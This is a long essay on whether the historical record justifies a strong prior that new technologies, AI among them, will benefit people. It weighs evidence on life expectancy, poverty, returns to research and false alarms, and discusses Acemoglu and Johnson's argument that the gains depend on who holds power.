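# Whether history supports a strong prior that new technologies benefit people

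## The question and the terms it needs

Over the last two centuries, most people have come to live longer and own more than their ancestors did, and new technologies played a large part in this change. Many writers treat this history as evidence about technologies that have barely begun to spread. At present they apply it mostly to artificial intelligence (AI), usually as a reason for confidence. The more general question is how much we can learn about the next large technology from earlier ones.

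In its simplest form the argument from history has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Technology has raised human welfare in the past.
2. AI is a technology.
3. So AI will probably raise human welfare.

Popular versions of the claim differ in strength. Michael McKenna, writing in The Washington Times (2026), lists farming, iron, ships, weapons, steam engines, vaccines, computers and much else, and concludes that every item "made life better for all of us". CSTA's *Technology has Vastly Improved our World* (2019), an article from an association of computer science teachers, cites worldwide figures showing that extreme poverty fell from 85% of people in 1800 to 9% in 2017, while average life expectancy rose from 31 years to 72. A Washington Examiner column concedes that each advance hurts some producers but holds that consumers gain far more than those producers lose. The Economist's *Pessimism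 v progress* says only that history "still argues, on the whole, for optimism".

None of these is a proof, since the next case could go badly even if the past went well. The argument depends on the word "probably", but its premises contain no probability. Premise 1 describes the total effect of a long history, whereas the conclusion concerns one case. Getting from one to the other requires some idea of how often technologies turn out well and which technologies to count.

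### Prior, base rate and reference class

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before looking at evidence specific to the case. A reference class is the set of past cases someone chooses as comparable to the new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set.

Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) includes a passage from *Superforecasting* in which Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner explain how to estimate the chance that a particular American family, the Renzettis, owns a pet. They advise starting with the share of all American households that own a pet, which they put at 62%, and only then adjusting for whatever one knows about the Renzettis. American households are the reference class, and 62% is the base rate. A forecaster who puts the chance that the Renzettis own a pet at 62%, before learning anything else about them, is using the base rate as a prior.

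A base rate is a count of things in the world and a prior is a degree of belief, so we need a rule to connect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives one, the Principle of Direct Probability: P(A | relfreq(A) = x) = x. Someone who learns that a fraction x of a suitable class has feature A should believe to degree x that a given member has it. The rule needs an exception for people who have more specific evidence. For example, a forecaster who has seen the Renzettis' dog should ignore the national average. The rule also doesn't specify what makes a class suitable.

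The pet example shows how quickly this becomes difficult. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2021 Household Pets*, 49.6% of occupied homes had a pet, well below Tetlock and Gardner's figure for what looks like the same class. The rate was 56% among homeowners and 38% among renters, and 57% in households with children and 46% in those without. If the Renzettis rent their home and have two children, renting lowers the estimate and having children raises it, and unless somebody has counted renters with children, there is no base rate for families like them. Members of a narrower class are more like the Renzettis, but there are fewer of them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man's chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels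 in their surname.

The choice of class matters much more with technologies. *The technology bucket error*, a 2023 essay, argues that "all tech" is not a valid reference class, because ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses share very little that bears on whether they do good, and one could just as accurately class AI as a weapon or an alien mind. A reader replied that "technological progress is good" can still serve as a rule of thumb, as long as enough evidence can override it. These positions are close, since a rule of thumb that gives way to evidence is a prior, and the remaining disagreement is about how strong it should be.

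The strength of a prior makes a large practical difference. If someone is 99% confident that a new technology will be beneficial, their odds are 99 to 1. Suppose they then see evidence that is ten times more likely if the technology is harmful than if it is beneficial. Bayes' rule divides the odds by ten, to 9.9 to 1, so their confidence falls only to about 91%. Someone who began at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, ends at 3 to 20, or about 13%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they now disagree about whether to go ahead. It therefore matters whether history justifies the 99% or only the 60%. There have been too few changes as large as farming or industry for counting them to settle much by itself.

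### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Technology has raised human welfare" can mean at least three different things, and the conclusion about the next technology is a fourth.

- The aggregate claim: technology as a whole has raised average human welfare over the long run.
- The single-technology claim: most individual technologies raised it.
- The transition claim: the people alive while each large change was under way gained from it.
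- The forecast: the next large change will be good.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, if nine out of ten inventions each lower welfare by one unit and the tenth raises it by fifty, the aggregate claim is true and the single-technology claim is false. If nine each raise welfare by one unit and the tenth lowers it by fifty, most of the inventions are beneficial but together they cause a large net loss.

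Likewise, either the transition claim or the aggregate claim can be true while the other is false. A new way of producing food might impoverish the first three generations who depend on it and enrich the thirty that follow. Transition harm is the loss that falls on people alive while a technology spreads, even if later generations gain. The reverse can also happen. Farmers who install pumps over an underground reserve of water may prosper all their lives and leave their grandchildren dry wells. If most technologies worked like the pumps, everyone alive during each change would gain, but the long-run result would still be bad.

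The forecast could be wrong even if the other three claims were true, because the next technology might be of a different kind or because a record that is good on average can include bad cases. It could also be right after a terrible record, if people had learned from their mistakes.

McKenna's column shows how easily a writer can shift from one of these claims to another. McKenna argues that every listed innovation helped everyone because otherwise people "would not have" adopted it. But adoption shows, at most, that the adopters expected to do better by accepting the technology than by refusing it, given what others were doing. An army that takes up muskets because the neighbouring army has them may be choosing sensibly, and both countries may still be worse off than when neither had any. The poverty and life-expectancy figures from CSTA are better evidence, but they bear directly only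 on the aggregate claim, and they cover only two centuries. Even for that claim, someone has to show that technology caused the improvements rather than, say, laws or political change in the same years.

Writers on this question differ over which of the four claims they accept. Some think technology's record is very good, others hold that gains come late and depend on who has power, and others find the record too short to rule out disaster.

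### Whose welfare

"People" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the average person, all people added together, or the worst off. Suppose that farming doubled the population of a valley and left each inhabitant a quarter worse off than the foragers before them. Average welfare would fall by a quarter and total welfare would rise by half, so two historians could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether farming was good for people. Judging by the worst off can also give a different answer from judging by the average, because average welfare can rise for a century while the poorest households gain nothing. Most of the statistics in this debate are averages, and most writers do not say why they prefer them.

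Accounts of whether life has improved usually leave out animals. Karnofsky's *Has Life Gotten Better?* is unusual in acknowledging this. It charts a rough guess at human quality of life from the earliest humans to the present, but Karnofsky warns that a chart for animals would probably look very different, because the rise of factory farming was a huge loss for them, and finds the overall trend hard to judge when animals are included.

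### Measuring the welfare of the dead

Nobody surveyed medieval peasants about how their lives were going. Historians work with substitutes, and each substitute leaves something out.

Life expectancy is the most familiar measure. To calculate the usual version, period life expectancy, demographers take the death rates at every age in a single year, apply them to a hypothetical group of newborns from birth onwards, and average the ages at which the group would die. If death rates fall after that year, babies born in it will live longer on average than the figure. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) explains that the figure is also very sensitive to deaths in infancy. In a population where three babies in ten die at birth and everyone else dies at 60, life expectancy is 42, even though nobody dies at that age. Life expectancy also measures only the length of life, so it could rise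 by ten years even if people spent all of those years in pain.

Real wages measure pay by what it can buy. Historians calculate them by dividing money wages by the price of food, rent, fuel and other goods, which works where account books survive and where people worked for pay. Many people instead farmed their own plots, worked unpaid in a household, or were enslaved. A wage series also leaves out how long or how dangerous the work was, and a family can earn more in a year just by working more hours.

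Stature, or adult height, can be used to measure the living standards of people who left no written accounts. Steckel (2008), in *Biological Measures of the Standard of Living*, compares the body to a machine that uses food as fuel for labour, fighting infection and growth. Average height therefore reflects net nutrition in childhood, meaning the nutrition left for growth after the demands of disease and work. It measures deprivation better than luxury, because once children have enough to eat, extra income adds little height. Adult height can also miss childhood deprivation if children later catch up in growth. Steckel's study of some 48,000 enslaved Americans found that the children were among the smallest ever measured. Owners fed them little meat until they began to work at around ten. They then grew so fast that as adults they were only about half an inch shorter than Union Army soldiers.

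For most of the human past, skeletons are the only direct evidence of people's health. Archaeologists look mainly for three signs of stress in early life: defects in tooth enamel, stunted growth, and porous patches on the bones of the skull. The meaning of these signs is less certain than their confident use suggests. Malnutrition can cause grooves in enamel, but so can infection, injury, poisoning or heredity, as *Cortical Bone Loss in Barcelona Across Time* notes. Doctors today rarely report the porous patches, and *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* infers that either archaeologists have read too much into them or doctors are overlooking a warning sign. *Frailty or resilience?* points out that bone can do little except grow, waste away or change shape, so several diseases leave similar marks, and that researchers often do not know how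 many healthy people would show the same marks.

Violent death is the last of the usual measures. For early periods the evidence again comes from bones, such as dented skulls, badly set fractures and weapon wounds. Bones can lead to undercounts, because a spear through the stomach may leave no trace, and to overcounts, because a fall can break an arm just as a club can. For later periods there are also court records and estimates of deaths in war. Historians report violence either as a yearly risk or as a share of all deaths, and the share rises when disease recedes, even if people are no more violent. Karnofsky counts these data among the hardest to interpret in a long inquiry into past quality of life. He also wants better evidence on slavery, the position of women, happiness and mental health, for which even less survives from the distant past.

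The measures can disagree. In England between 1760 and 1800, real wages fell by almost 0.3% a year while life expectancy at birth rose by five years (Gallardo Albarrán 2022, *Industrialization, health and human welfare*). After 1800, wages rose and life expectancy stagnated. Someone who looked only at wages would call the earlier period bad and the later one good, while someone who looked only at life expectancy would conclude almost the opposite. Gallardo Albarrán and Herman de Jong combined income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality in a single index, which fell before 1800 and rose after it. The index settles the matter only for readers who accept its weights, including how much income a year of life is worth.

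### A short timeline

Anatomically modern humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, according to The New Yorker's *How Civilization Started* (2017), though some scholars favour 300,000. For nearly all of that time they lived by foraging, meaning hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. It arose separately in several parts of the world and took thousands of years to displace foraging in most places.

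Industrialisation began in Britain in the second half of the 1700s, with mechanical spinning, better steam engines and iron smelted with coke. If the human past, on the shorter estimate of its length, were a single day, farming would begin at about 10:30 p.m. and industrialisation less than two minutes before midnight.

The great fall in mortality came later still. Steckel puts world life expectancy in 1800 at perhaps 25 years and CSTA puts it at 31, a gap that shows how rough such estimates are. By 1900 life expectancy had passed 30, but almost all of the gain was in Europe, its settler offshoots and Japan, where people could expect to live about 46 years, compared with 26 elsewhere. Most of the worldwide rise has therefore come in the last 125 years or so. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* page gives 73 years for 2023, with improvement at every age and in every region. It also records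 large drops, even after 1945, from the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, HIV/AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa, the Rwandan genocide and COVID-19.

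## The case that technology's record is strongly good

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes the boldest version of this case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that everything good depends on growth. In his view, markets pass the gains to everybody because lower prices leave buyers with more money to spend. He thinks there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", including the problems that technology creates, and he applies this to AI as well as to electric light.

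Other holders of the view claim less. Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, which champions technological progress, values science, technology and industry only because they "ultimately promote human well-being", as he writes in Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, the outline of his book. In a Big Think interview, *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*, he adds that progress is not inevitable and takes choice and effort. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, describes two centuries of enormous improvement in his essay there, *The short history of global living conditions* (2016), but he also denies that any "iron law" guarantees that it will continue.

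Pinker and Tupy (2025) give technology only part of the credit. In *The Golden Age of Humanity?*, an essay against admirers of medieval Christendom, they attribute the improvement to knowledge and sympathy, meaning science and trade but also Enlightenment writers' arguments against slavery, torture and religious persecution.

All of these writers accept the aggregate claim. Only Andreessen comes close to treating the success of the next technology as settled.

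### The long series

The main evidence for this view is a few statistical series that begin around 1800. The best known is world life expectancy, which has more than doubled since then. The table shows others, with American figures from *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022).

| Measure | Early figure | Recent figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, Europe | 33 years (1800) | 79 years (2025) | Pinker and Tupy |
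| Life expectancy, United States | 47.3 years (1900) | 78.5 years (2018) | Jones and Summers |
| Children dying before age five, world | 43% (1800) | 4% (2021) | Our World in Data |
| People in extreme poverty, world | nearly 80% (1820) | under 10% (2019) | Our World in Data |
| People over 15 who can read, world | 10% (1820) | 87% (early 2020s) | Our World in Data |
| Income per person, United States | 1 (1820, as baseline) | 25 (about 2010) | Jones and Summers |

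Child mortality is the strongest of these. Counting deaths doesn't require converting old prices into modern ones, and the fall is so large that errors in the early figure hardly matter. If the true rate in 1800 was 30% rather than 43%, it has still fallen by more than four-fifths. According to Our World in Data, in 1800 more than a third of children in every country died before they were five.

A 25-fold rise in income over 190 years takes growth of only about 1.7% a year, which few people would notice from one year to the next.

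The poverty record looks different depending on whether one counts shares or people. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from nearly 80% in 1820 to a little under 10% in 2019, but the world's population grew from roughly one billion to almost eight billion. The number of extremely poor people therefore hardly changed. It was about 800 million in 1820 and somewhat less in 2019, while the number above the poverty line rose from perhaps 200 million to about seven billion. Someone who cares about averages or totals will call this a triumph, but someone who cares only about how many people live in misery will see little net change over two centuries. That number did rise a long way in between, and it has fallen steeply since 1990.

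To address the worry that Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* relied on flattering charts, Karnofsky went through all the charts on Our World in Data and listed the relevant ones, whichever way they pointed. Poverty, hunger, physical health and education had improved consistently. Suicide rates were mostly flat from 1950, obesity had risen since 1975 and deaths from drug use had risen since 1990. He found no good data series on job satisfaction or a sense of meaning. His check guards against a biased choice of charts, but it can't correct errors in the underlying data, nearly all of which came from Our World in Data.

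### How poor was the world in 1820?

The early poverty figure is much less certain than the one for child deaths. Roser's page gives a poverty rate of nearly 80% for 1820, Pinker and Tupy give 90% for the start of the nineteenth century, and CSTA's figure for 1800 is between the two. The World Bank has also changed its poverty line, from $1.90 a day in 2011 prices to $2.15 in 2017 prices and then to $3 in 2021 prices. It is harder still to know what any of these sums meant to a peasant who grew most of the family's food.

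Robert Allen, an economic historian, proposed a solution to part of this problem. He priced the cheapest basket of food, fuel, clothing and housing that would meet basic needs in each place, instead of converting one dollar figure into every currency. Michail Moatsos, who produced the estimates on Roser's page, carried this approach back to 1820. It makes the poverty line mean the same thing everywhere, but counting the people below it requires data on incomes. Household surveys cover most poor countries only from about 1980, so for earlier dates Moatsos had to combine estimates of national income and of how unequally people shared it.

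Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel dispute this step in *Capitalism and Extreme Poverty* (2023). They argue that national income estimates tend to miss what people took from forests, commons and their own plots. If a colonial government encloses a forest and the villagers must now buy firewood with wages, recorded income rises even when they have less wood. Sullivan and Hickel instead compared labourers' wages with the cost of a subsistence basket, and examined heights and death rates, in five world regions since the 1500s. They concluded that extreme poverty was not the normal condition before the nineteenth century, that it spread where colonial powers and employers dispossessed people, and that lasting improvement mostly came in the twentieth century, alongside labour, socialist and anti-colonial movements.

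Their evidence has gaps too. The wages are mainly those of unskilled men in towns, although most people lived in the countryside, and the comparison assumes about 250 days of paid work a year, which many labourers may not have found. Neither side can observe the poverty rate of 1820 directly. But the dispute doesn't concern the later figures. On Roser's figures, about half the world was extremely poor in 1950, more than a third in 1990 and under a tenth in 2019, and the data since 1990 are far better. Anyone using poverty as evidence that technology benefits people should probably rely on the figures since 1950 and treat the 1820 figure as a guess.

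### How much of the value inventors keep

Economists also support the optimistic view by arguing that inventors keep very little of what their inventions are worth. William Nordhaus made the standard estimate in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). A firm that halves the cost of making a product takes the whole gain as profit if it can hold the old price, but buyers get the gain if rivals copy the method and the price halves too. The way profits and prices respond to rising productivity therefore indicates who benefited. Using American data for 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first, that this share shrank by around a fifth each year as others caught up, and that innovators kept about 2.2% over the life of an innovation.

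Andreessen turns Nordhaus's estimate into a ratio of 50 to 1 and calls technological innovation "inherently philanthropic". The estimate can't support a claim that strong, because it divides the gain between buyers and sellers and leaves out harm to anyone else. A solvent could save its buyers $98 million, earn its maker $2 million and do $300 million of harm to people downstream. The buyers would still get 49 times as much as the maker, but people as a whole would be $200 million worse off.

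Jones and Summers ask a broader question: what does society get back for each dollar it spends on research? Studies of particular inventions can't answer this, because researchers tend to study the successes. Jones and Summers therefore take the whole economy, failed projects included, and imagine that everybody stops innovating for one year and then resumes exactly where they left off. The country saves a year's research spending. In return, it reaches every later level of productivity one year late, so it is poorer in each future year by one year's growth. The ratio of benefit to cost is

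ρ = (g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate (the rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones), and x / y is research spending as a share of national income. For the United States they use g = 1.8%, r = 5% and x / y = 2.7%. An economy that is 1.8% richer for ever has gained something worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of a year's income, and it has paid 2.7% of a year's income for it. Each dollar of research thus returns $13.30.

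Most of their chapter tests how far this number could fall.

- If research takes 20 years to pay off, the return drops to $4.90.
- If new ideas are useless until firms build them into new machines, the cost of the machines counts as well, and the return is between $4.00 and $5.30.
- If half of all productivity growth comes free, from workers getting better at their jobs, those last figures halve, to between $2.00 and $2.65.

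Other corrections raise the estimate. Official statistics overstate inflation and so understate growth, and national income leaves out most of the value of living longer. Correcting for inflation overstated by 1.1 percentage points a year raises the $13.30 figure to $21.50. The two economists settle on about $5 as a conservative figure and think $10 or even $20 quite possible.

This is good evidence that research as a whole has paid off. However, the reasons given for thinking the estimate too high don't include pollution, weapons or any other harm that national income misses. The method also depends on the assumption that growth would stop without investment in innovation. And because the result is an average over all research, it is only weak evidence for the single-technology claim. An average return of $5 could come from a few projects that achieved a great deal while most achieved nothing.

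### Alarms that came to nothing

Defenders of technology also point to a long run of warnings that proved wrong. Andreessen says growth has continued for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". This record might justify giving present warnings little weight if the earlier dangers never existed. But some predicted harms may have been avoided because people took the danger seriously and removed it, and those warnings would not have been safe to ignore.

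The fear that machines would abolish work looks mostly mistaken. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, had good reason to worry about their own trades, but the larger prediction that the country would run short of work did not come true. In 1964, American academics and activists warned President Johnson in a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, that automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income. Unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969. Tax cuts and war spending helped to bring it down, but this did not require limits on automation.

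Crawford's *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism* describes an 1898 speech in which the chemist William Crookes warned that Europe was running out of wheat. After surveying the world's wheat lands, he calculated that at the existing yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, demand would exceed supply after 1931. Raising yields to 20 bushels would take 12 million tons of nitrate fertiliser a year, but Chile, the only large source, exported just 1.2 million, and its deposits would not last. Crookes called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air.

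Crookes had predicted a shortage by 1931, but farmers brought in a record crop that year, partly because tractors and hardier varieties had made poor land worth ploughing, which he had not expected. His warning still seems worth making, because he was right about the need for nitrogen fertiliser. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process for turning nitrogen into ammonia, and it now supplies more than 99% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. Without it, billions of people now alive would starve.

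Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is a better example of a bad prediction. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. By 1968, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug and his team had developed wheats that resisted the fungus stem rust and had stalks short enough to carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. Mexican yields had already risen from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500. Since 1968, the food supply per person has grown by 28% in India and 20% in Pakistan, while their combined population has almost tripled. Slower population growth explains little of the increase in food per person. Crawford calculates that if India's birth rate had stayed at its 1960 level, the country would have had 956 million people in 1990 instead of 865 million.

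The Ehrlichs were right that population was outgrowing the old methods of farming, but wrong that nothing could be done. Borlaug had started work long before their book, so he was responding to the danger rather than to their warning. False alarms can do great harm when governments believe them, as fear of overpopulation did in India. The country sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone, and many states made water, ration cards and medical care conditional on the operation.

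Many less famous dangers were also real. Crawford, in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, describes how people welcomed electricity as safer than open flames, but it caused more fires at first. Insurers paid for a laboratory to test electrical goods, and by 1923 it had examined over 35,000 types of appliance. Smog took longer to address. A medical journal warned about car exhaust in 1923, but carmakers began intensive work on cleaner cars only when clean-air laws forced them to in the 1960s. By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides were down 76% from 1960s levels, and those of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were down 96%.

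The European Environment Agency tried to count false alarms more systematically. For a 2001 report, its editors asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The agency later reviewed 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated something harmless. According to the website Irish Environment, it accepted only four as false alarms: a swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about 30 of the others, the scientific evidence showed a real risk.

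However, four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. An article on Cambridge Network's website objects that the agency counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and there was strong evidence that the risk was low. A groundless warning that every government ignored could never count. This criticism seems fair, and it means the review is better evidence that critics cry "false alarm" too easily than that false alarms are rare.

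The failed predictions about jobs give some reason to discount similar predictions. The food, fire and smog cases instead suggest that people often succeed in dealing with a danger when they notice it in time and have the means to do so.

### Did technology cause the gains?

The most serious objection to the optimists is that the gains in their figures, though real, may not be due to technology, since laws, schools, unions and public health departments spread over the same two centuries as machines did.

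In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston separated income from other possible causes of longer lives. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person for the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, the points lay near a curve that rose steeply among poor countries and flattened among rich ones. Each curve also lay above the one for the period before, so life expectancy at a given income was higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s.

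A country's life expectancy can therefore rise because the country moves along the curve as it grows richer, or because the whole curve moves up. To separate the two effects, Preston used the 1930s curve to estimate what life expectancy would have been at 1960s incomes. Suppose a country's life expectancy rose from 40 to 55 years, and the 1930s curve gives 42.5 years at its new income. Income then explains 2.5 of the 15 extra years, or one-sixth. For the world as a whole, Preston estimated that higher income explained only 10% to 25% of the gain between the 1930s and the 1960s, and that other factors explained the rest.

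Preston's curves count against the view that growth by itself made people healthy. They do less damage to the claim about technology, because the gains that income doesn't explain came partly from vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides that poor countries could use without first becoming rich. But those gains also reflect schooling, foreign aid and better government, and the curves don't show how much each contributed.

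In *How Beneficent Is the Market?* (1999), the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that death rates in the leading industrial countries began to fall rapidly only in the later nineteenth century, well after economic growth had taken off. He thought markets were badly suited to fighting infection. A family that pays for a sewer connection also protects neighbours who pay nothing, so too few families will pay. Before anyone understood how cholera spread, buyers couldn't tell safe water from dangerous water, and sellers had no reason to find out. City governments and boards of health built waterworks, inspected food and organised vaccination where private firms had not.

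If Easterlin is right, Andreessen's view that technology and markets spread benefits by themselves leaves out much of what lengthened people's lives. Roser partly concedes this, writing that rising prosperity, public health measures and changes in social life at first did more for health than medicine did.

Jones and Summers reply that public health is applied research. Cities cleaned their water more effectively once Louis Pasteur and others had shown that germs cause disease, and governments campaigned against smoking because scientists had studied its effects. They quote a review by David Cutler, Angus Deaton and Adriana Lleras-Muney which concluded that "knowledge, science and technology are the keys to any coherent explanation" of longer lives. Easterlin would largely have agreed, since he also traced the fall in deaths to new knowledge of disease, but he objected to crediting the market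 for it.

The reply is weaker in some cases. London started building its great sewers after the stench of 1858, when most officials still blamed disease on foul air, so they adopted a good method for a mistaken reason. But the engineers still needed steam pumps and good cement. It is hard to find a large improvement in health that owed nothing to technique, if technique includes drains and hand-washing as well as machines.

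That is probably enough to save the claim that technology has been good overall, but it gives less reassurance about the next technology. The new methods were necessary for most of the gain in health, but in many cases they became useful only after a council raised a tax or a parliament passed a law. Anyone inferring from this record that a new technology will turn out well has to ask whether someone will raise the money or pass the laws it needs.

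## The case that gains come late and depend on who holds power

Easterlin thought that better health had to wait until governments acted. In *Power and Progress*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) make a similar argument about pay. They accept the aggregate claim that people are far better off than before industry, but they reject the idea, which they call the "productivity bandwagon", that whatever raises output will also raise wages. In their view, workers gain only if a new technology leaves them something valuable to do and they have enough power to claim a share of the proceeds.

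### Why more output per worker need not raise wages

What an employer will pay depends on how much output would fall if one worker left, which economists call the marginal product of labour. The bandwagon is an appealing idea because an employer whose workers make twice as much cloth can afford to pay them twice as much, but being able to pay more is not a reason to do it. A machine can raise the average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers, while lowering the marginal product.

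Suppose a workshop has ten weavers, and the owner earns a shilling on each yard of cloth after paying for the yarn. The tenth weaver has the worst loom. If anyone left, the remaining nine would use the better looms, so output would fall by only eight yards a day. The owner then installs a machine that does most of the weaving, and the tenth worker mainly carries yarn and sweeps.

| Yards a day | Before the machine | After the machine |
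|---|---|---|
| Nine workers make | 92 | 196 |
| Ten workers make | 100 | 200 |
| Average per worker, with ten | 10 | 20 |
| Added by the tenth worker | 8 | 4 |

Output per worker has doubled, but the most the owner will pay to keep a tenth worker has fallen from 8 shillings a day to 4. If every other workshop has bought the same machine, the weavers cannot find better pay elsewhere, and he can pay all ten of them 4 shillings. His daily wage bill falls from 80 shillings to 40, and the amount he keeps, before the cost of the machine, rises from 20 shillings to 160.

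If rivals copy the machine and the price of cloth falls, buyers get much of this gain, as in Nordhaus's estimates. The weavers benefit only through the cloth they buy, and poor families spend most of their money on food. Cheaper cloth also makes the tenth worker's four yards worth less to the owner.

Some standard economic models rule this outcome out from the start. In the Cobb-Douglas function, a common formula for output,

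Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technique. An extra worker adds (1 − a)Y/L, which is a fixed fraction of the average product, so a rise in A lifts both by the same proportion. The machine in the workshop instead changes a, from about 0.2 to about 0.8, because it takes over tasks that people used to do. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that no general theorem makes the two products move together. They do allow that wages should keep up if returns to scale are constant and firms can keep buying capital without driving up its cost. Accumulating that much capital takes time, which may be one reason why wages can lag for decades and then recover.

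Automation can also benefit workers sooner than that. Cheap cloth may sell so well that the owner fills a second room with machines and needs people to run them, or other trades may grow and compete for his staff. The owner may also find new tasks for his workers. If the tenth worker learns to design patterns that add 12 shillings to the day's sales, the owner will pay up to 12 shillings a day to keep that worker.

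An employer with power over his workers may still pay them less than the value they add. A worker who adds 12 shillings a day but can't join a union or find another employer might get only 6. In early industrial Britain, the law stopped workers from bargaining together, and mill owners agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

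### Spinners, weavers and peasants

The British cotton industry provides an example of each outcome. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. Many spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn created demand for hand weavers because there was not yet a good weaving machine. Weaving was easy to learn, many former spinners took it up, and it paid well for about twenty years.

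When the power loom spread, handloom weavers had no similar trade to move into, because spinning already relied on machines and the new factories hired too few people. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo seems to have changed his mind as this was happening. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, and two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that it could. The weavers who did enter factories could no longer choose when to work and when to eat, as they had at home.

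The same paper's figures make other explanations hard to dismiss, however, because weavers' pay began to fall before there were many power looms. Rates for muslin were dropping soon after 1800. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, nearly twice as many weavers as in 1788. That many people entering an easy trade could have pushed pay down without any machine. The power loom is a better explanation for why pay never recovered than for why it first fell.

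The book's other cases range more widely. English peasants were no wealthier in 1300 than in 1100, MIT Sloan (2023) reports, although farming improved and cathedrals were built in those centuries. Windmills enriched lords and clergy who could force peasants to work. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1794, which separated the fibre from the seeds, made cotton more profitable and intensified slavery in the American South. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, persuaded investors to back a canal in Panama, where 22,000 people died.

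On this account, conditions in Britain improved from about 1850, as railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, more men gained the vote, and unions won the right to negotiate. In *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, a review for the Journal of Economic Literature, Scott Morton (2024) calls the thesis radical and highlights its central claim that governance, rather than competition, determines whether society benefits.

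### Do the cases support the theory?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks that many of the book's examples don't support its argument. In *Book review*, he is astonished that the book lists Haber's work on fertiliser among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity because Haber also developed chemical weapons. The fertiliser feeds billions of people. Smith also notes that Panamanians are now much richer than their Central American neighbours. The deaths during the canal's construction show how brutally its promoters treated their labourers, but they aren't evidence that the finished canal enriched only a few.

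Smith's best counterexample is the clothing industry in Asia. Chinese factories used later versions of the machines that supposedly impoverished Lancashire, and Chinese wages soared. Incomes in Bangladesh, which also depends on making clothes, have tripled since 1990. Similar machines had different results in different places, which fits the claim that the setting matters. The example is harder to reconcile with the claim that one can sort technologies into those that help workers and those that replace them. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that Chinese factories sold to the whole world and drew workers from poor farms, so demand for labour grew as it had during the spinning boom. But that would mean the size of the market mattered more than the kind of machine.

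The distinction between automation and new tasks is hard to apply in other cases too. The book credits the telegraph with creating work, and Smith asks why its operators should count for more than the messengers it replaced. City Journal raises the same objection to the contrast between textiles and railways, because cheap cloth also needed shopkeepers, dockers, sailors and people to build and repair the machines. If we can tell whether automation or new tasks had the larger effect only by checking whether wages rose, the theory can't explain why they rose.

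Acemoglu gives a partial answer in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), where he cites work by the economist David Autor and others that identifies new tasks directly instead of inferring them from wages. By his summary, such tasks account for 40% to 50% of the work Americans now do and for much of the growth in wages after the Second World War. This is evidence for the theory in the postwar United States, but nobody has offered a similar count for Britain in the age of the telegraph.

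His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, asked for any case since 1945 in which automation had lowered real wages overall in a rich country. Acemoglu didn't name one. He replied that other technologies were spreading at the same time, so the effect of automation can't be isolated from national wages. He cited his finding with Pascual Restrepo that industrial robots had reduced wages in the American places and occupations most exposed to them. Smith lists several later studies in which employment rose with automation, many of them at the firms that adopted robots. Those studies don't quite settle the matter either, because a firm with robots can hire more people by taking customers from a competitor that then lays off workers.

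Another, simpler explanation is that wages grew slowly in early industrial Britain because productivity did. Smith quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimates that between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by only about 16% and real wages by about 12%. If so, employers had few gains to withhold, and productivity growth was raising wages, but slowly.

### Can anyone steer technology?

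Even if Acemoglu and Johnson are right about the past, it doesn't follow that a society can choose its technologies. Smith says the book has no example of a union or government pushing a firm to use a different kind of machine to benefit workers. When unions insisted on training in the 1960s, they were helping their members adapt to machines that firms had already chosen. Acemoglu says in the interview that Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers created new jobs when they brought in robots, while American firms did less of this. So firms do make different choices with similar technology, but the example doesn't show that a government could have made the American firms choose better.

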